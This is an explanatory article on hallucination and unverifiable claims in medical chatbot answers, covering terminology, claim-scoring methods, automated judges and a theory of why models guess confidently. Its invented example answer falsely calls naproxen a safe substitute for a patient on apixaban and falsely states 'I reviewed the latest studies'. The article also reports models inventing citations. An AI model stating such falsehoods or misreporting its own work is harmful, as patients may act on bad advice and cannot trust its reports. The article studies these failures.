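# Hallucination and unverifiable claims in clinical language model answers

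## What a clinical answer asserts and which claims can be checked

A language model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or unsupported by the material its answer should rest on. In medicine, such errors can do real damage and are hard to find. An answer about a drug or a symptom usually makes several statements, all in equally fluent prose. A reader could confirm some of them from a product label in a minute, but others are wrong, and a few concern things the reader has no way to look up.

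A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far, including the user's question, any hidden instructions and the part of the answer already written, to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It then adds one of the more likely tokens and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it to predict the next token across a vast body of text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Generating an answer this way does not involve looking up facts, so many products add retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers. The model still composes the answer token by token.

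In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Some people use specialised versions. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found 6,233 custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's public store in January 2026, though most had hardly any users.

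Clinicians also ask models about doses, drug interactions and guidelines. Some use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Officials and consultants use models to gather evidence and draft health policy. The text that could show an answer to be right is different in each case, and most of the terms below are for keeping track of these differences.

### Claims and the sources that settle them

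A *claim* is one statement that a reader can judge on its own. A sentence may contain several. For example, "Ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory, can cause stomach bleeding" contains two. The *reference source* is the text someone checks the claim against, such as a guideline, a patient's record or the transcript of a consultation. A claim is *supported* if the reference source fully establishes it and *contradicted* if the source shows it to be false. A claim is *unsupported* if the reference source does not establish it, even if it is true or another source establishes it. A claim is *unverifiable* if no source available to the person checking can confirm or refute it.

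An unsupported claim may still be verifiable. Suppose a draft note gives 2019 as the year a patient stopped smoking, but nobody mentioned a year during the consultation. The claim is unsupported by the transcript, though an old clinic letter may still establish it. If no letter exists and the patient cannot remember, the claim is unverifiable for everyone at the consultation. An *omission*, meaning clinically relevant information that the model left out, is a different fault and needs its own count, because a note with no false sentences can still lack the patient's penicillin allergy.

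Research on automatic summarisation had earlier distinguished output that conflicts with the world from output that departs from a given text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. A summary is *faithful* if it stays within what the article supports and *factual* if it is true. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material that is in the article. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, a former mayor. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the article does not contain. Maynez and colleagues called such an addition a factual hallucination if it was true, as when one system correctly dated the election to 2016 although the article gave no year. Over 90% of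 the extrinsic additions were wrong. The systems are long obsolete, but the distinction also applies to medicine. A discharge summary can faithfully reproduce an error in the record, or add a true diagnosis that the record lacks.

Later writers adopted these terms with small changes. Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, describe extrinsic content as content that the context can neither verify nor refute. Such content is unsupported but not necessarily unverifiable, because another document may verify or refute it.

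The measured hallucination rate also depends on how much inference the checker allows. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Augnito, used a language model to judge clinical notes that a model had written from 100 consultation transcripts. When the judge accepted only what someone had explicitly said, it marked 35% of claims as hallucinated on average. When it also accepted paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, with a medical knowledge base to consult, the figure for the same notes fell to 9%, close to the 10% that human annotators found. The looser standard is closer to how doctors write, but it counts "likely peptic ulcer disease" as supported when a patient has described burning stomach pain and antacid use. A later reader of the note cannot tell whether the doctor or the software drew that conclusion.

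Studies define "hallucination" differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with the word in the title. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In other papers, a hedged guess or even "I don't know" could be counted the same way as a confident falsehood. Of the 24 first authors Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

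Definitions of hallucination vary as much in medical studies. Ogundoyin and colleagues use one term for false, outdated and unverifiable content. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration restrict the term to plausible errors and separate harmless ones from those that affect performance. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites a broader definition that covers any misleading medical information that could harm decisions, so a true statement could qualify. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the definitions differed. Two published hallucination rates are comparable only if both studies used the same definition and, in particular, treated unverifiable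 claims the same way.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory with no intent to deceive. That word now has two conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, uses it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist through every rephrasing, and would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion". University of Glasgow researchers proposed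 "bullshit" in 2024, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly agrees, arguing that models can bullshit because they issue statements without first assessing them for truth, but that with suitable guardrails they need not. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the label, arguing that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none, and that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass finds north through a magnetic field. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, keep the word and define an index for it: 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement's being true and what it then asserts. A score near 1 means that the model's assertions hardly depend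 on its own estimates of what is true. The choice of term matters little to someone checking a dose, since none of these words distinguishes a contradicted claim from one that merely lacks support.

### Why a claim may resist checking

Many answers name no source. A reader told that "studies show that magnesium relieves night cramps" has to search the literature, and a failed search proves little because the studies may be indexed under other keywords. A named source helps only if the reader can find and open it. If a thorough search shows that a cited article does not exist, the claim that the article reported something is false. If the article exists but is behind a paywall, and the abstract lacks the figure in question, a reader without a subscription cannot verify the claim.

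Claims about a particular patient are hard to check for a different reason, which is that medical records have gaps. The patient's record could settle a claim like "You have tolerated this drug well before," but if no reaction is listed, the patient may still have had one that nobody wrote down.

Readers cannot check a vague claim even when they can open every source. Liang and colleagues use the term "weasel words" for phrases such as "many experts say", which sound authoritative but commit the writer to nothing. "Some patients may benefit from a lower dose" has the same problem, since almost no trial result could refute it. Hedging with "may" is appropriate, however, when the evidence is weak. People also disagree about which texts have such faults. When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to identify weasel words, unsupported assertions and similar faults, agreement between raters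 was 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some claims cannot be checked against a source because of what they assert. "You will be back at work in six weeks" is a forecast, which cannot be checked until the six weeks have passed. "Most patients return to work within six weeks" describes past cases, so a reader can look it up. Value judgements such as "The benefits outweigh the risks" are even harder to check, because they combine facts about benefits and risks with a view on how much each should count. A guideline can show that an expert panel reached that judgement, but not that a patient who dreads a particular side effect ought to share it.

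Lastly, an answer may include statements about the model's own work, such as "I reviewed the latest guidelines." The model generates this sentence token by token, like the rest of the answer, so the sentence is not evidence that any review took place. The user can check part of the claim only if the product displays the documents it retrieved.

Whether a claim is unverifiable therefore depends on who is checking it. A university librarian can read the paywalled trial, and a hospital doctor can read a record that the patient has never seen. Granstedt and colleagues similarly note that how plausible an error looks depends on the viewer's expertise. They show a CT image, reconstructed by an AI system from reduced data, that contained loops of bowel that were not in the patient. The error was evident only when the image was compared with a reference image made from the complete scan. The same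 applies to text, so a study that reports a share of unverifiable claims has to state who checked them and what information they had.

### An invented answer in eight claims

The following answer is invented. A patient who takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that reduces clotting), asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The chatbot replies:

> Apixaban slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen is an NSAID that can cause stomach bleeding, and taking it with apixaban raises your risk of bleeding. Naproxen is a safe substitute. Your stomach lining is healthy enough for a few days of treatment. Black stools can be a sign of stomach bleeding. I reviewed the latest studies on this interaction before answering.

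NSAID stands for non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug. In this example, the patient checks the answer at home against the US labels of all three medicines, using an ordinary internet connection.

| Claim | Status | What settles it for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban makes blood slower to clot | Supported | Apixaban label |
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID | Supported | Ibuprofen label |
| Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | Supported | Ibuprofen label |
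| Taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding | Supported | Both labels |
| Naproxen is a safe substitute | Contradicted | Naproxen label: also an NSAID, with the same bleeding warning |
| This patient's stomach lining is healthy enough | Unverifiable | Nothing at hand |
| Black stools can be a sign of stomach bleeding | Supported | Ibuprofen label |
| The model reviewed the latest studies | Unverifiable | Nothing at hand |

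Five claims are supported, one is contradicted and two are unverifiable. The answer also omits the labels' advice that people on anticoagulants ask a doctor before taking either painkiller.

A different checker would fill in the table differently, though the patient's own table would stay the same. A gastroenterologist who had examined this patient's stomach last month would have some evidence about the lining. If the company that runs the chatbot checked its logs and found no search, the claim about reviewing studies would move from unverifiable to contradicted.

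Instead of guessing about the stomach, the chatbot could have declined to answer or said that the answer is not known, which is called *abstention*. It could also have expressed more confidence in some claims than in others. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so that of a hundred answers given with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. Here the chatbot stated all eight claims with the same certainty, so the patient cannot tell from the wording which ones to doubt. A question can also contain a *false premise*, an invented or mistaken detail that the model may accept and build on. An example would be asking how much naproxen is safe with apixaban.

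The naproxen claim is the dangerous one, and the true claims around it make it easier to believe. A patient who looks up the first four statements will find them correct and may reasonably stop checking. That would be reasonable with a human adviser, since someone who can explain why ibuprofen and apixaban should not be taken together has probably studied pharmacology and would know about naproxen too. The inference is weaker for a language model. Its training documents cover common drugs many times over but contain nothing about this patient's stomach, so getting the drug facts right is almost no evidence that it is right about the stomach. The bleeding warning also makes the answer sound cautious, because the chatbot has just ruled out one painkiller on safety grounds and seems to have chosen the next with the same care.

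Expertise offers some protection, but Passerini and colleagues point out that a person must already have the right answer to reliably avoid being misled. *Black Box Warning* describes an early example in which infectious disease specialists asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organised, and might have satisfied a non-specialist. But it recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths in such patients.

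Users also don't seem to single out the bad answers. Ogundoyin and colleagues compared accuracy scores for the store's 1,000 most popular medical chatbots with their conversation counts and reviews, and found correlations close to zero. The accuracy scores are a rough measure because they came from repeated answers to a single exam-style scenario, and noise alone would pull the correlations toward zero. None of this evidence isolates how true claims affect readers' responses to the false ones beside them. That would take an experiment in which some readers see the naproxen sentence alone and others see it in its full paragraph.

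## How answers are split into claims and scored

Labelling the eight claims about apixaban by hand takes a few minutes. Researchers who compare models have thousands of answers to label, so they leave most of the work to software, usually other language models. The procedure has five steps: split the answer into claims, discard whatever is not a factual claim, find evidence for the rest, label each claim against its evidence, and calculate a score from the labels.

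In *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the first four steps to build a Chinese dataset of 7,409 claims from a model's answers to 1,321 medical questions. One answer, to a person with gastritis, included the claims that drugs such as omeprazole reduce stomach acid and that a hot water bottle can ease stomach pain. A language model split the answer into self-contained statements and picked out those that outside evidence could test. A further filter, for claims important enough to check, kept the omeprazole claim and dropped the one about the hot water bottle. Software then fetched the top three Google results for the omeprazole claim and extracted the relevant sentences. Finally, a model proposed a label, which annotators with medical backgrounds reviewed.

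Across the dataset, the evidence fully supported 66% of claims, partly supported 21%, and refuted 1%. For another 10%, the evidence was on topic but neither supported nor refuted the claim, and for 2% it was irrelevant. A study that recorded only "supported" or "not supported" would count a third of the claims as failures, even though the evidence contradicted very few of them.

The labels depend heavily on the instructions for the labelling step. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses a model to check claims against a summary by the patient's own clinician and label each one supported, contradicted or not addressed. Under the prompt, the model must label a plausible claim "not addressed" if it is missing from the summary, regardless of general medical knowledge. Certainty is part of the claim, so a note that states pneumonia as a fact contradicts a summary that raises it only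 as a possibility. Other tools apply the same steps to other evidence. SourceCheckup checks claims against the web pages an answer cites, and VeriFact checks them against the patient's record.

### From biographies to medical answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of the procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three early commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the results against Wikipedia. The annotators worked with "atomic facts", short sentences that each hold one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. An answer's score is the share of its checked facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

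The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold there, and warned against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable. All three assumptions are harder to satisfy in medicine, where doctors can disagree about whether a patient's symptoms support a diagnosis, a wrong dose matters more than a correct drug class, and guidelines conflict.

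Even for biographies, the label "not supported" covered several things. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's facts that had been labeled this way. Thirteen conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven could be judged unsupported only by reading the whole page, often because the page did not mention them, as with a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. Five were subjective, and annotators had labeled three by mistake.

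Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VeriScore* that FActScore and its successor SAFE treat everything in a text as checkable. SAFE, for example, had extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" as claims. VeriScore's extractor keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and ignores opinions, fiction and advice. The software then searches Google for each claim and gives a model up to ten results to judge it by.

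A search doesn't always settle a checkable claim. Annotators compared 320 extracted claims with search results and found 176 supported (55%), nine contradicted (3%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims as "unsupported". A low VeriScore may therefore mean that the model was wrong, or that ten search results were not enough to settle its claims.

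VeriScore also rewards detail. Precision, P, is the share of extracted claims that are supported. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by K, the typical number of claims in answers to such prompts, and is capped at 1. The score for an answer is 2PR / (P + R). An answer with five supported claims out of six has a precision of 0.83, but if K is 20, its recall is 0.25 and its score is 0.38. Because recall depends on the number of supported claims and doesn't account for clinically important omissions, five more supported facts about ibuprofen would raise the score even if the answer didn't tell the patient to ask a doctor first.

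In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested both splitters on medical answers and found that FActScore's produced too many claims and VeriScore's too few. The answers were 300 replies to patients by verified doctors on a Reddit forum, which a language model had rewritten in the style of a chatbot, adding explanations and sympathy but no new medical advice. FActScore's splitter produced 28.6 claims per answer, many of them useless. VeriScore's produced 3.9, and none for 15% of answers. MedScore's own splitter, designed for this kind of text, produced 13.6. The researchers also checked every claim from three of the answers by hand and found 14 of FActScore's 75 usable, 9 of VeriScore's 10 and 28 of MedScore's 39. That sample is very small, but the claim counts for the full set fit the same pattern.

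Much of the difference comes from how people talk to patients. MedScore's instructions exclude expressions of empathy ("Your pain can be very tiring") and narrative ("I spoke with your doctor") as unverifiable, because no medical reference work could confirm them. They turn orders such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" into declarative statements, because textbooks describe treatments and seldom issue commands. They also keep conditions attached to the statements they qualify. FActScore's splitter had turned a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon" into the claim "The tests are rare", which was not in the answer.

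Keeping instructions improves on VeriScore, because patients act on them. But rewriting an instruction as a factual claim can change what is checked. If "take ibuprofen" becomes "ibuprofen relieves pain", the claim is true even though the advice is bad for someone on apixaban. Leaving out narrative also means that a chatbot could invent a consultation with a colleague without lowering its score. "I reviewed the latest studies" would be removed before checking, and so, probably, would the claim about the patient's stomach lining.

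The choice of splitter and evidence can affect a score more than the quality of the answers does. When GPT-4o judged the claims without reference texts, the same set of answers scored 32% with FActScore's splitter, 70% with MedScore's and 82% with VeriScore's. With MedScore's splitter, the answers scored 63% when checked against a library of medical texts and 93% when checked against the doctors' original replies. Huang and colleagues advise against relying on any single score.

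Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) question in *MedSNIP* whether medical answers should be split this finely. A lab value means little without its reference range, and if "A because B" becomes two claims, both can be true while the "because" is wrong. They regrouped 5,755 single claims into 2,524 "snippets" that keep such reasoning together, but left isolated false statements separate so that the true statements around them would not hide them. Annotators then labelled each snippet twice, once as general medicine and once for the patient in the question. The two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). The patient-specific judgement matters more at the bedside, but annotators agreed on it less, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 compared with 0.66 for general correctness.

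### Four scores for the apixaban answer

The answer about apixaban and ibuprofen had five supported claims, one contradicted claim (that naproxen is a safe substitute) and two unverifiable ones. There are at least four reasonable ways to calculate a score from those labels.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, out of all claims | 5/8 | 62.5% |
| Supported claims, out of those that could be settled | 5/6 | 83.3% |
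| Hallucination rate, counting unverifiable claims | 3/8 | 37.5% |
| Hallucination rate, not counting unverifiable claims | 1/8 | 12.5% |

A FActScore-style count that kept all eight claims would give a score of 62.5%, because unsupported claims lower the score. Discarding the two unverifiable claims during splitting would raise it to 83.3%. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on pancreatic cancer, counts a claim as an error only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, label it incorrect. Under that rule, the unverifiable claims would probably not count as errors, giving an error rate of 12.5%.

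The splitter can also change the score without changing what the patient reads. If it added three trivially true claims, such as "Apixaban is a drug", the share of supported claims would rise from 5/8 (62.5%) to 8/11 (73%).

Many medical studies score whole responses rather than individual claims, calling a response hallucinated if any part of it is. The apixaban answer fails by that measure. Longer answers fail more often, even if each claim is equally reliable. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 14% of three-claim answers and 43% of eleven-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim.

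All of these measures weight the naproxen claim the same as the statement that ibuprofen is an NSAID. Weighting claims differently would require someone to choose the weights. For example, if the naproxen claim counted ten times as much as each of the others, the supported share would fall from 62.5% to 29%.

### Sorting errors by their consequences

Sorting errors into levels of severity avoids choosing a number, though someone still has to draw the boundaries. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) did this for orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. Between 26 May and 2 June 2026, they asked five general-purpose models 100 questions each, without web search, and collected 500 responses. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented. The invention was the subject of 20 questions, and in the other 25 it was a detail in a realistic clinical question, such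 as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones.

Experts often disagree about the right answer to a clinical question, but a confident description of an appliance that does not exist is unsupported no matter who checks it. The coding rules therefore flagged a response to one of the 45 questions about invented items if it was at least 500 characters long and contained no hedging phrase.

On a permissive count, 449 of the 500 responses (89.8%) contained a hallucination, and on a strict count, 371 (74.2%) did. The permissive count included every citation that the software had not verified, even if the database request had failed, and the 78 responses that make up the difference had no other fault. The strict count included only citations for which the search finished and found nothing. A missing record does not prove that a citation is invented, since the databases do not cover every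 journal or guideline. Allaf and Ozcan therefore separately looked up all 143 DOIs (permanent article identifiers) from the 69 responses in which no citation could be verified, and found that none existed.

They then sorted the faults into three tiers by what a clinician who believed the response might do:

- **Clinical:** the content could change a treatment decision. This tier holds invented protocols, outdated clinical claims and numbers that the authors judged wrong. It applied to 65 responses (13.0%).
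- **Operational:** the content could waste time or money, as when a clinic tries to order an invented appliance. It applied to 98 responses (19.6%).
- **Epistemic:** the content makes checking harder but leaves the recommendation alone, as with an untraceable citation or a discovery credited to the wrong person. It applied to 420 responses (84.0%).

A response could fall into more than one tier. The permissive rate was about seven times the clinical one, and the models differed much less on the clinical tier:

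| Model | Any hallucination, permissive | Any hallucination, strict | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Much of the spread in the permissive column reflects how the models cite. Llama gave 10.8 citations per response, and 49% of them could not be found. Claude gave 3.0 per response, and 16% could not be found. On the clinical tier, no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The study had only a 56% chance of detecting a difference as large as the six points it observed, so this result does not show that the models are equally safe.

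Allaf and Ozcan also separated wrong numbers from unsourced ones. They reviewed 53 responses that software had flagged for numerical claims without verified support, and judged that nine contained a wrong value and 36 were acceptable but unsourced. They could not decide about the other eight. Among the 45 they could classify, counting every flagged response as an error would have inflated the error count fivefold.

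Clinical-tier faults appeared in 60 of the 225 responses to questions with an invented element (26.7%) and in 5 of the 275 other responses (1.8%). Part of this difference comes from the coding rules, which allowed an invented protocol to be recorded only if the question contained an invention. The rules also help explain the differences between topics. Among questions with an invented element, the rate of clinical-tier faults was 70% in cephalometrics (measurement of the skull from X-rays) and zero for landmark studies. The inventions in cephalometrics were mostly concepts and protocols, which belong to the clinical tier, while invented trials and authors belong to the epistemic tier.

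The 13% figure depends heavily on where the authors drew the line between tiers. When they redrew it in other ways, the clinical share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. They defined the tiers themselves, after their main analysis, and no outside clinician rated the responses. They acknowledge that classing an invented appliance as only "operational" is debatable, because a clinician might plan treatment around it. They also asked each model each question only once. Nearly half the questions deliberately included a false premise, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often models err in ordinary use.

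The rules also miss some errors, so 13% could be too low. For the 55 questions without an invention, a response could be placed in the clinical tier only if it contained a wrong number or one of four listed outdated statements. Ordinary bad advice, such as offering naproxen to a patient on apixaban, would not have counted, nor would an omission. The comparison between counting rules is more reliable, and it showed that rankings by overall hallucination rate largely reflected citation habits.

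### How far automatic judges can be trusted

Most of the scores above depend on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another. Testing a judge requires claims with known labels, and the labels contain mistakes too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and examined the cases where capable models disagreed with the official label. Of 1,749 examples, 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Fixing the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models as judges.

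Seo and colleagues made the judge's task easier by discarding about 42% of the statements, which a model had classed as ambiguous or unverifiable, and by allowing only two labels. Chen and colleagues kept a label for claims that the evidence leaves open, and models did badly on it. On a 0 to 100 score that combines precision and recall, people scored 70 at identifying such claims, GPT-4o scored 40, and two of the other models scored about 4. In one case, the claim gave a normal range for a liver enzyme, and the model labelled it "partially supported" although the evidence described the enzyme without mentioning any range. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but a judge with this weakness will pass unsupported claims on familiar topics.

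Judges can also be too strict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they found support for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also for 35% of those it had rejected. VeriScore was also unstable. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, and replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points. The texts were biographies and general answers, and nobody has shown that the same error rates hold in medicine.

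Studies that compare judges with clinicians usually report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance is necessary because most claims are supported, so raters who usually answer "supported" will often agree by chance. If two raters each mark a random 90% of claims as supported, they will agree on 82% of claims. A raw agreement of 93% then corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.6.

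In the 2026 studies, agreement between LLM judges and human experts depended heavily on the task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.85 for answers to patients' questions about surgery, where judge and physicians used the same four well-defined categories. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of eye-care questions, the judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely than a resident did on accuracy (0.79 against 0.66) but less closely on completeness (0.44 against 0.57), so it is less useful for finding omissions. Results were weakest for hallucinations. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* tested six open models on summaries for radiologists, and their consistency with the experts in spotting hallucinations was between 0.37 and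 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that were not there.

Much of the appeal of automated grading is its speed. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes an automated judge that graded summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. Human graders can also be unreliable. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), three medical students at first agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29. On a sample of 100 items, the students matched the final reference labels 80% to 89% of the time, and GPT-4o matched the labels 94% of the time.

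A judge may also grade an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, without splitting the answer into claims. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this method by inserting a single error into each answer and scoring both versions. Many errors, including a hundredfold overdose, did not change the score. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair, and concluded in 80% of their reviews that the error would change diagnosis or management. Rubrics worked when a criterion named the fact in question but tended to fail when nobody had foreseen the mistake. Checking the answers against retrieved documents caught some of the missed errors, but it also flagged the original answers.

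If a judge's error rates are known, researchers can correct the measured hallucination rate. *Med-HEAL* uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists devised to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. The corrected rate is (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 13.5% of claims, the corrected hallucination rate is 10%. The correction does not identify which flags were mistaken, and in this example a third of the flagged claims are sound.

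## Why models state guesses as confidently as facts

Language models state well-founded claims and guesses in the same plain declarative sentences. The most developed explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. The researchers argue that learning to predict text produces errors even when the training text contains none, and that later training fails to remove the errors because the usual tests reward guessing.

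### Why writing true statements is hard

Kalai and colleagues first argue that pretraining, the initial round of training on next-token prediction, produces errors even if everything in the training text is true. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, and for some facts it has no way to do so.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A text with even one falsehood is an error, and "I don't know" is valid. They then imagine a sorting task. Half the texts in it come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error".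 For every model, the following holds:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** (for "is it valid") is the share of texts that the model labels wrongly in the sorting task.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- **δ** is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the cut-off, p̂(T) is the total probability the model gives them and p(T) is their total probability in the training distribution.

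Suppose a model mislabels 10% of texts, there are 100 erroneous texts for every valid one, and δ is 0.02. Then at least 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 17% of what it writes will be wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the mislabelled texts. An error above the cut-off has more than a 1/|E| chance of appearing in the model's writing but only a 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing in the sorting task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The other mislabelled texts are valid ones below the cut-off, to which the model gives too little probability. When δ is small, the model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can receive at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

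Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its score on the training objective. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything.

This calibration concerns the model's probabilities and may not show in its wording. A model that gives 365 dates roughly equal chances of being someone's birthday will still write one of them. It will use the same kind of sentence it uses for Einstein's birthday, because people write about birthdays that way.

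The bound is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for "By how much does this antibiotic raise the blood level of that drug?" A yes-or-no question such as "Do these two drugs interact?" has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones that appear in its training text. A famous person's birthday appears there many times, while an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to link the error rate on such facts to the share that appear only once. If a naturalist has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if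 many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it.

In their idealised setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the model will get at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do about this well, so the bound is nearly tight.

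Labels, pharmacy websites and textbooks all repeat the usual over-the-counter dose of ibuprofen, just as many sources repeat a famous person's birthday, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an error. But a rare drug interaction may be described in only one case report. If a fifth of the interaction facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts errors on roughly a fifth or more of questions about such interactions. The errors fall mainly on interactions the text never mentioned, as the model may remember those that appear once.

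But real drug interactions are only partly arbitrary. A model that has learned that two drugs depend on the same liver enzyme can infer, as a pharmacist would, that one may raise the level of the other, but not how much the level rose in the one published case.

A term that is common in clinical practice can be very rare in the text a model is trained on. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, compared how often abbreviations appear in hospital discharge notes and in public collections of training text. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, a collection of several terabytes. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to explain it. Across a larger set of abbreviations, models did better on those that were more common in their training text, and larger models did better than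 smaller ones on the rare abbreviations.

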